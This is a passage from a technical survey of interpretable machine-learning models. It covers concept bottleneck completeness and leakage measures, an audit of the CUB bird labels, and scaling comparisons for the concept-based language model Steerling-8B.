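Each input enters a unit through a single curve, so a program can calculate the ANOVA terms almost exactly without sampling. On artificial data with interactions among three to six inputs, MJBoost's error was up to 13 times lower than the EBM's. On 35 real regression tasks, MJBoost was more accurate than the EBM on 21 and less accurate on two, and its typical error was 29% lower on average. On 32 yes-or-no tasks, the two were about equally accurate.

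For the regression tasks, Cheon and colleagues also calculated how much of MJBoost's own variance comes from single features and pairs. The median was 99.2%, but losing the remaining 0.8% can still add substantially to the error of an accurate model. If a model leaves 2% of the variance unexplained, losing another 0.8% makes its squared error 40% larger and its typical error 18% larger. Part of MJBoost's advantage may also come from better curves or from tuning, since the comparison used the EBM with its standard settings.

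### What the vocabulary leaves out

The completeness score, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures the share of a network's accuracy above guessing that remains when it must predict from the concept scores. To calculate it, an analyst trains a small network to reconstruct the original network's activations from the concept scores, then runs the rest of the original network on the reconstructed activations.

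The small network can combine the concepts in any way, so the limits of a weighted sum don't lower the score. In the odd-or-even task of Yeh and colleagues, which extends XOR to many concepts, the full set of concepts is complete, but a weighted sum of them explains none of the variance if all combinations are equally likely.

The accuracy of an ordinary concept bottleneck with a linear final layer gives a rough lower limit on completeness. On CIFAR-100, where random guessing is right 1% of the time, the results of Yuksekgonul and colleagues give a limit of about (52.0 − 1) / (70.1 − 1) = 0.74 for their general concepts and 0.85 for concepts better suited to the labels.

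The number of concepts matters too. In practice, a model needs many more than the eight yes-or-no concepts that could in principle distinguish 200 bird species. The same calculation for the strict bottlenecks of Marcou and colleagues gives 0.74 with 22 bird concepts and about 1 with 112. For animals, it gives 0.73 with nine concepts and 0.99 with 85.

### Why random words can score so well

Accuracy also rises with the number of concepts when their names are meaningless, as with the random strings used by Tapli and colleagues. An image-text model turns even a meaningless string into a list of numbers, which defines a direction along which photographs differ. A photograph's score for the string is a mixture of the network's activations, and the final layer can combine many such scores to recover the information needed for the prediction.

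Projecting a fixed weight vector over d activations onto the span of k random directions keeps, on average, a fraction k/d of its squared length. With 512 directions and 2,048 activations, that is a quarter. The lost fraction is why the error bound of Srivastava and colleagues contains the factor 1 − k/d. Classification accuracy falls less than the bound suggests, because a prediction is correct as long as the right label has the highest logit, even if that logit is inaccurate.

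To make comparisons between sets of concepts fairer, Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts as

NEC = (non-zero weights in the final layer) / (number of labels)

The number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of non-zero weights per label, so a model with 1,000 non-zero weights for 200 bird species has an NEC of 5. An analyst raises the penalty on weights until every model has the same NEC, then compares their accuracy. With only five scores per label, the final layer can no longer combine hundreds of random mixtures to rebuild the original weights, but a meaningful concept such as "yellow breast" should still be useful on its own.

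The control is imperfect, since random concepts reached 68.9% accuracy on birds at an NEC of 5. NEC limits how many scores each label uses but not how many the program can choose from. There are about 255 billion ways to pick five scores from a pool of 500, and some of them will suit a given species by chance. A fair test therefore also needs a random set of concepts of the same size, with the same backbone and NEC.

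### Scoring accuracy and names together

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, propose a single score that falls when a model gains accuracy by using the wrong concepts. Their metric has no connection with the Guide Labs product called Clarity. It combines three quantities, each between 0 and 1. Sparsity is the share of concepts that are switched off for a given photograph. Precision is the share of the switched-on concepts that the photograph really shows, according to human labels. Accuracy is the share of photographs that get the right label. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

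Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

Clarity is the harmonic mean of sparsity, precision and accuracy, so it stays close to the smallest of the three values. A model with sparsity 0.84, precision 0.15 and accuracy 0.83 has an ordinary average of 0.61 but a Clarity of 0.33.

Panousis and Marcos tested models on bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes. Some models learned to detect the attributes from human labels, while others used CLIP's similarity between the photograph and the attribute's name. For each kind, they tried three ways of switching concepts off:

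| Source of scores | Concepts on per photograph | Accuracy | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 8 | 68.8% | 17.5% | 0.37 |
| CLIP | 14 | 76.4% | 18.2% | 0.38 |
| CLIP | 51 | 83.2% | 15.3% | 0.33 |
| Human labels | 11 | 77.5% | 53.8% | 0.72 |
| Human labels | 18 | 77.3% | 47.4% | 0.67 |
| Human labels | 49 | 80.0% | 33.9% | 0.56 |

The most accurate model had the lowest Clarity. About 85% of the concepts it switched on were wrong, and it gained far more from extra concepts than the models trained on human labels did. Panousis and Marcos's two example birds have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so roughly 9% of concepts chosen at random would be correct. CLIP's scores detected these attributes barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.565.

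The method for switching concepts off probably explains how the model can reach 83% accuracy with such poor scores. The method uses CLIP's full description of the photograph, and its training rewards only predicting the correct label and using few concepts. The pattern of which concepts are on can therefore carry information about the species, whatever the concepts are called.

Earlier designs had a similar problem when Panousis and Marcos gave them the same attributes. The label-free bottleneck was 70.1% accurate with a precision of 16.9%, and the post-hoc bottleneck was 55.5% accurate with a precision of 10.9%, close to random choice. Panousis and Marcos note that these designs were meant for much larger vocabularies. A standard bottleneck trained on human labels had the highest precision, 65.3%, and an accuracy of 61.7%. Its published Clarity is 0.63, but that figure matches a version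 of the formula that omits sparsity. With sparsity included, it would be 0.71, almost equal to the best model's 0.72.

Models with very different precision can get a similar share of concept judgements right, because most attributes are absent from any given photograph. The CLIP model with eight concepts per photograph got 88.2% of judgements right and the best model 90.2%, but their precision was 17.5% and 53.8% respectively.

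Clarity has limitations too. Precision doesn't penalize a model for missing concepts, so a model can score well by identifying only a few obvious ones. The metric also requires human labels for every photograph, which few collections have.

To test whether Clarity matches human judgement, Panousis and Marcos showed 50 people the switched-on concepts and their contributions for 30 photographs each, and asked whether the model had probably chosen the right label. Average trust in a model had a correlation of 0.97 with its Clarity and 0.94 with its precision alone. The published significance values imply that these correlations rest on only eight models, too few to establish that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does. The correlation between trust and accuracy was −0.47 and not statistically significant.

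## Do concept scores carry only what their names say?

Panousis and Marcos tested bird models that could often identify the species even when most of the concepts they switched on were wrong. A correct concept score can also carry information that its name doesn't describe. For example, a "yellow breast" score might be high for both warblers and wagtails but slightly higher for warblers. This leakage lowers label fidelity, though accuracy often rises and the contributions still add up exactly.

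### How correct scores can reveal the class

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the correct yes-or-no values can't separate them. But suppose the concept scores come out like this:

| Photograph | Fur | Tail | Rounded scores | 50 × (fur − tail) | Answer |
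|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1 and 1 | +2 | Cat |
| Dog | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1 and 1 | −2 | Dog |

Every score rounds to the correct value, yet a weighted sum of the two scores identifies the animal.

Joint training encourages this pattern because it minimises the label error plus λ times the concept error. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If all the scores were 0.90, the concept error would be 0.2107 per photograph, and the label error would be 0.693, the value for a coin toss. Moving the scores to 0.92 and 0.88 raises the concept error to 0.2112 but lowers the label error to 0.127. This shift lowers the total error unless λ is above 1,000, and even then a smaller shift with larger weights would lower it.

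Leakage also makes correcting a score risky. The dog has fur, so a person might raise its "fur" score from 0.88 to 1. The sum then becomes 50 × (1 − 0.92) = +4, and the answer changes from "dog" to "cat".

### The first experiments

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage by giving each model only one of the ten concepts in the knee X-ray data that Koh and colleagues had used to test their bottlenecks. When they predicted the arthritis grade from the true value of that concept, the typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. Koh and colleagues' unconstrained network had an error of 0.441, so a single score named after one feature of the knee could carry nearly everything that an ordinary network uses.

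When Margeloiu and colleagues trained the two stages separately, the errors were close to those with the true concept values. They concluded that independent training, in which the final layer learns from the true values, may be the only scheme that works as intended. But even for independently trained models, saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score, raised doubts about what the scores depend on. On bird photographs, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. The researchers caution that saliency methods may not suit bottleneck models.

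In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that leakage can occur without joint training. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a network to score the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so their true values could not help tell odd digits from even ones. They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict odd or even from the two scores. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

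The concept network was never given the odd-or-even labels, so its training did not reward encoding them. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". For example, a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it might score 0.02 where the 0 scores 0.001. Two such scores roughly place each image relative to the others, and the second network can learn which positions belong to odd digits.

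Incidental design choices affected how much extra information leaked into the concept scores. On artificial data where the true concept values gave 74.5% accuracy, the raw scores gave 95.9%. Squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy to 89.5%, although the concepts were the same.

Mahinpei and colleagues also found that two plausible remedies failed. They tested the first, adding an unnamed neuron to hold whatever the concepts lack, on a task that depended on three independent yes-or-no quantities, only two of which had named concepts. The true values of those two allow 75% accuracy, but without the extra neuron, a jointly trained bottleneck exceeded 90% by encoding information about the third in the named scores. With the neuron, the named scores still carried that information, and the neuron didn't reliably learn the missing quantity. The second remedy, forcing the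 concept scores to be uncorrelated, fails because uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other, as x and x² do when x is equally likely to be positive or negative.

### Passing on only yes or no

Havasi and colleagues therefore studied hard bottlenecks, which pass only yes-or-no values to the final predictor. Bottlenecks that pass on the probabilities are called soft. These are some of their results on photographs of 200 bird species:

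| Bottleneck | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The measure of concept accuracy is strict, because one mistake among the 112 concepts counts as a failure. In the first row, with little weight on the concepts, the model almost never got them all right but still identified 82% of the birds.

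An ordinary hard bottleneck predicts each concept separately, so it can't represent that "fur" and "scales" exclude each other. An autoregressive one predicts the concepts in sequence, using its earlier predictions to make each later one. On the birds, this raised concept accuracy by 13 points and nearly matched the best soft model at recognising species, but training took about five times as long as for a soft model. On hospital records, where the task was to predict a score that warns of a patient's deterioration, the autoregressive model was the most accurate.

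Rounding limits how much information each score can carry, but many rounded scores together can still carry a lot. When Mahinpei and colleagues used 100 meaningless yes-or-no concepts, a network classified digits as odd or even with 78% accuracy, compared with 92% when it received the unrounded probabilities.

### Measuring leakage as information

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with information theory. Let H(y) be the uncertainty about the label, and let I(c; y) be the amount by which knowing c reduces it. Their concepts-task leakage score compares a predicted concept ĉᵢ with its true value cᵢ. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a guide to evaluating bottleneck models, adopts it in this form and averages it over all concepts:

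leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

In the cat and dog example, the true value of "fur" is always "yes", so it gives no information about the label. But the predicted score, 0.92 or 0.88, is enough to determine the label, so the leakage is 1, the highest possible value.

Their other measure, interconcept leakage, looks at pairs of concepts. It takes the amount that one predicted score reveals about the other and subtracts the amount that one true value reveals about the other. In the same example, a "fur" score of 0.92 implies a "tail" score of 0.88, although the true values of the two concepts are independent.

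Parisini and colleagues report that the two scores strongly predict how a model behaves when people correct its concepts, and predict it better than existing measures do. They also found that concept embedding models, which by design carry extra information about the label, leak information between concepts too.

According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), leakage occurs when the concepts don't contain everything that the input reveals about the label, so any extra information in the scores helps the final layer predict the label. But Havasi and colleagues found leakage even when the list of concepts was complete, and attributed this to concept predictors that can't represent how concepts depend on each other. Joint training increases leakage, especially when λ is small.

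*Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated both scores for four designs, using one training run of each:

| Design | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

A leakage of 0.052 means the average concept score removes about 5% more of the uncertainty about the label than the concept's true value would. The energy-based model has almost no leakage, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Low leakage is therefore reassuring only if the model uses its concepts to predict the label.

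Accuracy can reveal leakage too. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as a model's accuracy minus that of the best possible predictor given the true concepts. In the experiment with the missing 4s and 5s, this is 69% − 50%, or 19 points. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead gives every training image the concept labels of another, randomly chosen image, so that the labels carry no information about the image or its class. If a retrained model can still predict the class, the information must have come from somewhere other than the concept labels. In the paper's tests, label-free bottlenecks leaked strongly, while the paper's own design, which represents how concepts depend on each other, showed no sign of leakage.

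All these measures use the concept labels as ground truth. If the labels list what is typical of a species instead of what a photograph shows, a model could recognise the species, predict its typical concepts and appear to have no leakage.

### The labels behind the bird results

Much of the evidence about concept bottlenecks comes from one collection of photographs, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB). *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, October 2026) showed that CUB's usual labels have this problem.

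For the original collection, one crowd worker per photograph recorded which attributes the bird had. To reduce errors, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every photograph of the species the same 112 labels. A photograph of a sparrow therefore has a label for leg colour even if a branch hides the bird's legs. Most later research has used these labels.

Saralajew and colleagues found that the species labels agree with the workers' labels on only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Agreement is still just 84% where the worker was completely certain, so hesitant workers aren't the main cause of the mismatches. Some mismatches occur because the concept is out of sight in the photograph. Others occur because the vote removes differences within a species, such as those between males and females, or because the worker made a mistake. In almost two thirds of the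 mismatches, the worker recorded a concept that the species label marks as absent.

A model that predicted exactly what the workers saw in each photograph would therefore score about 82% on the species labels. The standard bottleneck and the concept embedding model in the audit scored 95%. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can score this high only by using cues to the species to predict concepts, including ones that aren't visible. In the extreme case, a model that recognised the species and looked up its attributes would have perfect concept accuracy.

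This changes how we should read some earlier results. The autoregressive model of Havasi and colleagues got all 112 concepts right on 81.4% of photographs and the species right on 81.7%. We would expect such similar figures from a model that recognises the species first, although they don't prove that this one does. Marcou and colleagues' linear layer identified every bird from the correct concept values, probably because each species has its own fixed list of labels. The attributes visible in a photograph may reveal much less about the species.

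To estimate how much less, Saralajew and colleagues trained a linear model, a small neural network and boosted trees to classify each photograph from the workers' labels. The neural network did best, with 37.5% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Published concept models exceed 70% accuracy.

They call 37.5% the centre of a reference band, not an upper bound. A single worker labelled each photograph, and labelling mistakes lower the figure. A photograph can also show details that a yes-or-no label omits, such as the exact shade of a yellow breast. A model could therefore do somewhat better than 37.5% using only what its concepts describe, but the gap to 70% still needs an explanation.

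### Where the extra accuracy comes from

One possibility is that the prediction bypasses the concept scores. To test this, Saralajew and colleagues froze the trained models and fitted a new linear layer that predicts the species from the scores alone. They then repeated the test with rounded scores:

| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy | From scores | From rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
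| Joint bottleneck | Per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding | Per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | Per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding | Per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The concept embedding model loses 7 to 15 points of accuracy when the new layer receives only its scores. Most or all of the missing information is in the lists of numbers the model stores for each concept, since a linear layer fitted to those lists comes within two points of the model's own accuracy or slightly exceeds it. The ordinary bottleneck loses much less, so most of its information about the species is in the scores. With species labels, rounding the scores removes almost none of this information, so hard concepts give little protection when the concept labels themselves identify the species.

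Saralajew and colleagues next looked for the design choices that let this information into the scores. They built a series of models in which only the concept scores could influence the prediction, and changed how much of the photograph each score could depend on. Most image networks let a score draw on nearly the whole picture, including the background. BagNet, a network that works on small patches, limits each score to one patch of a fixed size. The photographs are 224 pixels wide:

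| Area available to each score | Concepts right | Species right, from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Limiting the scores to 33-pixel patches lowers the recoverable accuracy from 72% to 43%, which is close to the reference band. Most of the species information in the full-view model's scores therefore seems to come from outside the patch that best shows the concept. The 29-point drop is only a rough measure of leakage, because some concepts are harder to detect in a small patch, which can't show the whole shape of a wing, and the two networks may differ in other ways. Saralajew and colleagues present the comparison as evidence of where the information enters rather than an exact breakdown.

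Adding joint training to the 33-pixel model also raised the bird-identification accuracy recoverable from its scores, from 43% to 55%, but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

The overall strength of a network's activations can carry information too. A concept score usually rises when the activations are larger, even if their pattern fits the concept no better. When the researchers removed this effect from a standard bottleneck by fixing the size of both the activations and the weights, concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

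Predicting all concepts from one shared set of activations doesn't explain the extra accuracy, because in these models it made the concept scores less accurate and less informative about the species.

### Which part of the bird a score depends on

Restricting each score to a patch makes it possible to check where the evidence for a concept comes from. For each concept the 33-pixel model detected correctly, Saralajew and colleagues found the patch with the highest score and measured its distance from the body part that the concept names. The table gives the share of cases in which the two were within about 34 pixels of each other:

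| Body part | Trained on species labels | Trained on photograph labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When all photographs of a species shared the same labels, scores for wings, bodies and tails depended mostly on the head. A bird's head is highly distinctive, and identifying the species from it is enough to predict all the labels. Labeling each photograph separately weakened this shortcut because the labels then varied within a species. This helped little with legs and tails, which are small and often near the edge of the bird.

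The researchers also ran a stricter test on pairs of concepts that share a description but belong to different parts, such as a black wing and a black tail. They checked whether the highest-scoring patch was closer to the correct part than to the other one. This happened in 57% of cases with photograph labels and 52% with species labels, compared with 50% expected by chance.

They then blurred the part that a concept names, which should lower the concept's score if the score depends on that part. In the 33-pixel model trained on species labels, where scores run from −1 to 1, the average drop was 0.437, compared with about 0.08 for blurring a random area. The drop was much larger for concepts that name the head (0.755) than for concepts that name other parts (0.135).

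Blurring the named part lowered the concept embedding model's scores, which run from 0 to 1, by only 0.034, and blurring a random area lowered them by 0.017. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, and someone who read only the concept scores could not tell why. Saralajew and colleagues cite a similar result for label-free bottlenecks, whose scores kept 87% to 90% of their value after researchers deleted the relevant region.

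The audit covers one collection of photographs, so its figures don't apply directly to tasks such as grading X-rays, where each image has its own concept labels. It also didn't test what happens when people correct the scores.

### Remedies and how far they work

Some remedies change how a model calculates or uses its scores. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) proposed Monte Carlo dropout in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*. This method runs a network repeatedly with random neurons switched off, and they report that it can produce soft scores without leaked information. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* restricts how concepts may influence each other and the label, so that the final predictor can't use irrelevant ones.

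Others limit the information itself. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes hard concepts as an ad hoc way of doing this. In February 2026, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, proposed a more direct one. Their training method aims to maximise

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β · I(X; C)

where X is the photograph, Z the network's internal activations, C the concepts and Y the label. The first two terms reward concepts that fit the activations and help to predict the label. The last term penalises them for holding information about the photograph, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In principle, the scores should keep what the label requires and lose the rest.

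Galliamov and colleagues added the penalty to several kinds of bottleneck. These are the accuracies without and with one version of it:

| Model | Birds (CUB) | Animals (AwA2) | Objects (aPY) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 70.8% → 72.6% | 87.6% → 87.4% | 79.7% → 86.0% |
| Hard, independent | 64.4% → 69.1% | 83.6% → 83.4% | not reported |
| Concept embedding, trained for corrections | 75.9% → 77.3% | 88.4% → 88.6% | 86.9% → 87.7% |
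| Autoregressive | 76.1% → 77.4% | 88.4% → 87.9% | 87.3% → 87.9% |
| Unconstrained network | 91.9% | 89.3% | 86.6% |

The penalty raised accuracy on birds and objects and made little difference on animals. On objects, the concept embedding and autoregressive models were more accurate than the unconstrained network with or without the penalty.

The penalty also reduced leakage, which Galliamov and colleagues assessed with two older measures, one for impurities within individual concepts and another for impurities spread across the whole set. For the soft joint model on birds, the first fell from 4.7 to 2.0, but the second fell only from 66.3 to 62.3. When they deleted the most useful half of the concepts, the first measure rose to 16.3 without the penalty and 13.2 with it. Some leakage therefore remains even with the penalty, particularly when important concepts are missing.

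It is also unclear whether the penalty works for the stated reason. Galliamov and colleagues estimated how much information the concept scores held about the photographs, and found less in the ordinary bottlenecks than in the penalised ones. They suggest that ordinary bottlenecks discard useful information along with the rest, but a penalty on information should not make a model keep more of it. Tests of six values of β were inconclusive. The improvements also depend on the baseline. The original autoregressive model of Havasi and colleagues, which trained for longer, was 81.7% accurate on the same birds, better than any of the penalised models.

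A further problem with the bird results is that a model trained on species labels must encode the species to predict those labels well, so the penalty can't remove this information without lowering concept accuracy. The penalised soft model is still 35 points above the 37.5% that Saralajew and colleagues obtained from the workers' labels. Labels for individual photographs address this problem more directly, but someone has to inspect every image.

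### Is the trade-off fixed?

The results on birds show that a bottleneck can become more accurate without leaking more. Replacing a hard bottleneck with an autoregressive one made both the concept and species predictions more accurate without passing on soft scores, and the information penalty reduced measured leakage while raising accuracy. Many published bottlenecks are therefore less accurate than they could be at their level of leakage, and better training can both raise accuracy and reduce leakage.

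Without leakage, a bottleneck's accuracy is still limited by its concepts, because it can't tell apart photographs that have the same true concept values. To do better, it needs more concepts, more detailed ones, or extra information from elsewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts leakage for this purpose when the concept list is incomplete. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) agrees that extra information about the label can be useful if it is well controlled, but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable.

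How close a bottleneck is to this limit varies greatly between tasks. On the bird photographs, the workers' labels allow an accuracy of about 37.5%, while an unconstrained network reaches 91.9%, so a model without leakage would probably lose much accuracy with the present concepts. On the knee X-rays, Margeloiu and colleagues found that the true values of all ten concepts predict the grade with an error of 0.16, compared with 0.42 for the jointly trained bottleneck. A model that detected these concepts more accurately could make much better predictions without any leakage.

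## Does the cost grow with model size?

Most of the accuracy losses so far come from classifiers that choose between at most a thousand labels. A general language model has to choose each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000, on any subject, and developers keep making such models larger. A developer might accept a fixed loss of two or three points in return for readable predictions, but a loss that grew with model size would rule out named concepts for the most capable models. To test whether the loss grows, Guide Labs trained small language models with and without a layer of concepts, and then one large model with the layer. This model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion parameters, the learned numbers in a network.

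### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

For each position in a text, an ordinary language model multiplies its final list of activations, the hidden state h, by a list of weights W_y to get the logit of each token y. In Steerling-8B the hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Before the model calculates the logits, a concept module writes the hidden state as a sum:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂, comes from 33,732 concepts that had names before training began, such as topics and writing styles. The unknown part, û, comes from 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels. The remainder is ε.

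A small network reads h and gives each known concept a score kᵢ between 0 and 1. Each concept also has an embedding Kᵢ, a list of 4,096 learned numbers that is the same for every text. The known part adds up these embeddings, each multiplied by its score:

k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + k_nK_n

The module builds the unknown part in the same way. Multiplying everything by W_y then splits the logit:

logit_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

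A known concept therefore adds kᵢ × (Kᵢ · W_y) to the logit of token y, where Kᵢ · W_y corresponds to the weight in the bird classifier. If "medicine" has a score of 0.8 and a weight of 1.5 for the token "doctor", it adds 1.2 to that token's logit.

Separate embeddings for all the unknown concepts would take more than 400 million numbers. Madsen and colleagues instead build these embeddings from a shared set of 256 directions, which cuts that total by a factor of about 15. As a result, the unknown part can vary in at most 256 directions, while the hidden state can vary in 4,096. Anything outside those 256 has to go into the known part or the remainder. This limit may explain why the researchers gained nothing when they raised the number of unknown concepts from three to five times the number of known ones.

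John Hewitt and colleagues built a language model around a sum before Guide Labs did. In their backpack language models, introduced in 2023, every word has several fixed "sense vectors". The model represents a position in the text as a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words so far, and the context determines the weights. Each sense then adds its own amount to every logit. The senses have no names in advance, so people work out what a sense means from the words it makes more likely. A backpack model needed 170 million parameters to predict text as well as an ordinary model with 124 million, and both are tiny by current standards.

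### Making the model use its concepts

The names come from Atlas, an automated labelling system. Language models first wrote about 500 million short tags for a sample of 6.6 million documents. Atlas grouped the tags into the 33,732 concepts, and a smaller model then labelled the whole training text, one short passage at a time.

Steerling-8B learned from this text by minimising the sum of four losses. One of these, the language modelling loss, measures how well the model predicts text. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, so it is trained to fill in randomly hidden tokens, whereas most language models only predict the next token.

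The concept loss compares the scores of the known concepts with the labels. A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which token, so the program calculates the probability that it occurs at least once. If a concept scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at three hidden tokens, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.93, so one high score is enough to match the label.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reconstruct the part of h that remains after subtracting the correct known concepts. The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts so that they don't carry the same information.

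The model could do well on all four losses and still make little use of the concepts, so Madsen and colleagues take two further steps. The first is teacher forcing, which replaces the predicted known part with the part calculated from the correct labels. They do this every time at the start of training, half the time later on, and not at all by the end of mid-training, a shorter stage that follows the main run. Teacher forcing helps because the predicted scores are unreliable early in training. It also gives the scores less opportunity to pick up hidden information, as in the independent training of Koh and colleagues.

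In a test on a smaller model, concepts matched their names less well when teacher forcing fell to zero early in training than when it stayed at half. A language model rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that each concept promotes most fit its name. This alignment score rose to about 3.7 with teacher forcing at half, but stalled near 2.6 when it fell to zero. The model performed equally well in both cases, so measuring performance alone would not have revealed the difference.

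The other step is dropout, which randomly deletes part of the remainder during training so that the output layer can't rely on it. The rate was 10% in the main run and 30% in mid-training. Mid-training also limited each token to its 32 strongest known and 128 strongest unknown concepts, so a reader has at most 160 concepts to look at per token, out of almost 135,000.

### Comparing models with and without concepts

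To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. The backbones had between 10 million and five billion parameters. For each of several computing budgets, they trained four to six sizes of model, giving the smaller ones more text, and estimated the lowest loss that the budget could achieve. The loss here is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct token. They then fitted a curve to the results:

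lowest loss = a × C^α

C is the amount of computation and α is a negative number. The more negative it is, the faster the loss falls as computation increases. They also estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. The brackets give 90% intervals:

| Models | α | Fall in loss with ten times the computation | Loss with unlimited computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 12.9% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
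| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 14.9% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 11.5% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 15.3% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Losses are comparable only within each pair, because the two kinds of model solve different tasks.

The module also changed the best model size for a given compute budget, C. For next-token models, the best size grows as C^0.528 without concepts (interval 0.503 to 0.551) and C^0.621 with them (0.580 to 0.698). Ten times the compute makes the best model 3.4 times as large without concepts and 4.2 times as large with them. For diffusion models, adding concepts raised the exponent from 0.632 to 0.686.

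Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount for each kind of backbone, and that the performance lost to interpretability does not grow with scale. The results show no sign of such growth, but a change in the exponent is different from a constant gap in loss, which would leave the exponent almost unchanged. Taken literally, the curves imply that the models with concepts catch up by about 2% for every tenfold increase in computation in the next-token family and by about 4% in the diffusion family, and would eventually overtake the ordinary models.

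The researchers don't claim that this will happen. They attribute the steeper curves mainly to the fixed list of concepts, which disadvantages the smallest models. The smallest backbone has nine million parameters, while its concept module has 74 million, or 89% of the model's total. Much of such a model's computation goes to concepts it is too small to use well. As the backbone grows, this disadvantage fades and the loss falls faster than it otherwise would. The same effect could hide a real performance penalty that grows slowly with size. Starting with larger models, or giving smaller models shorter lists of concepts, would help to separate the two effects.

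The comparison also covers a narrower range of computation than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues describe. Budgets ran from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations for the models without concepts and from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ for those with them, so the two ranges overlap by only a factor of ten. Only Steerling-8B used much more computation, at 7.6 × 10²² operations, and it has no counterpart without concepts.

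An earlier set of paired models supports the same conclusion. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) compared models with and without concepts at three sizes on five benchmarks. The two accuracy curves almost overlapped, and they called interpretability a "fixed tax".

### Forecasting the large model

Although Steerling-8B has no twin, Madsen and colleagues could test whether it continued the trend of the smaller models with concepts. They fitted a second formula to the small diffusion models:

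loss = L∞ + A/P^α + B/D^β

P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L∞ is the loss that remains with unlimited computation. α and β are exponents, and this α is different from the one in the table. The formula forecast a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, which used almost 250 times as much computation as the largest models in the fit. The actual loss was 2.72. The simpler curve, which has no L∞, forecast 2.25.

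Both forecasts were too optimistic. A loss of 2.72 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.6% for the correct token, compared with 7.4% for a loss of 2.61. Bushnaq's warning about converting loss into computation also applies to this seemingly small difference. Even with the steep exponent of −0.072, closing the 0.11 gap in loss would take about 1.8 times as much computation.

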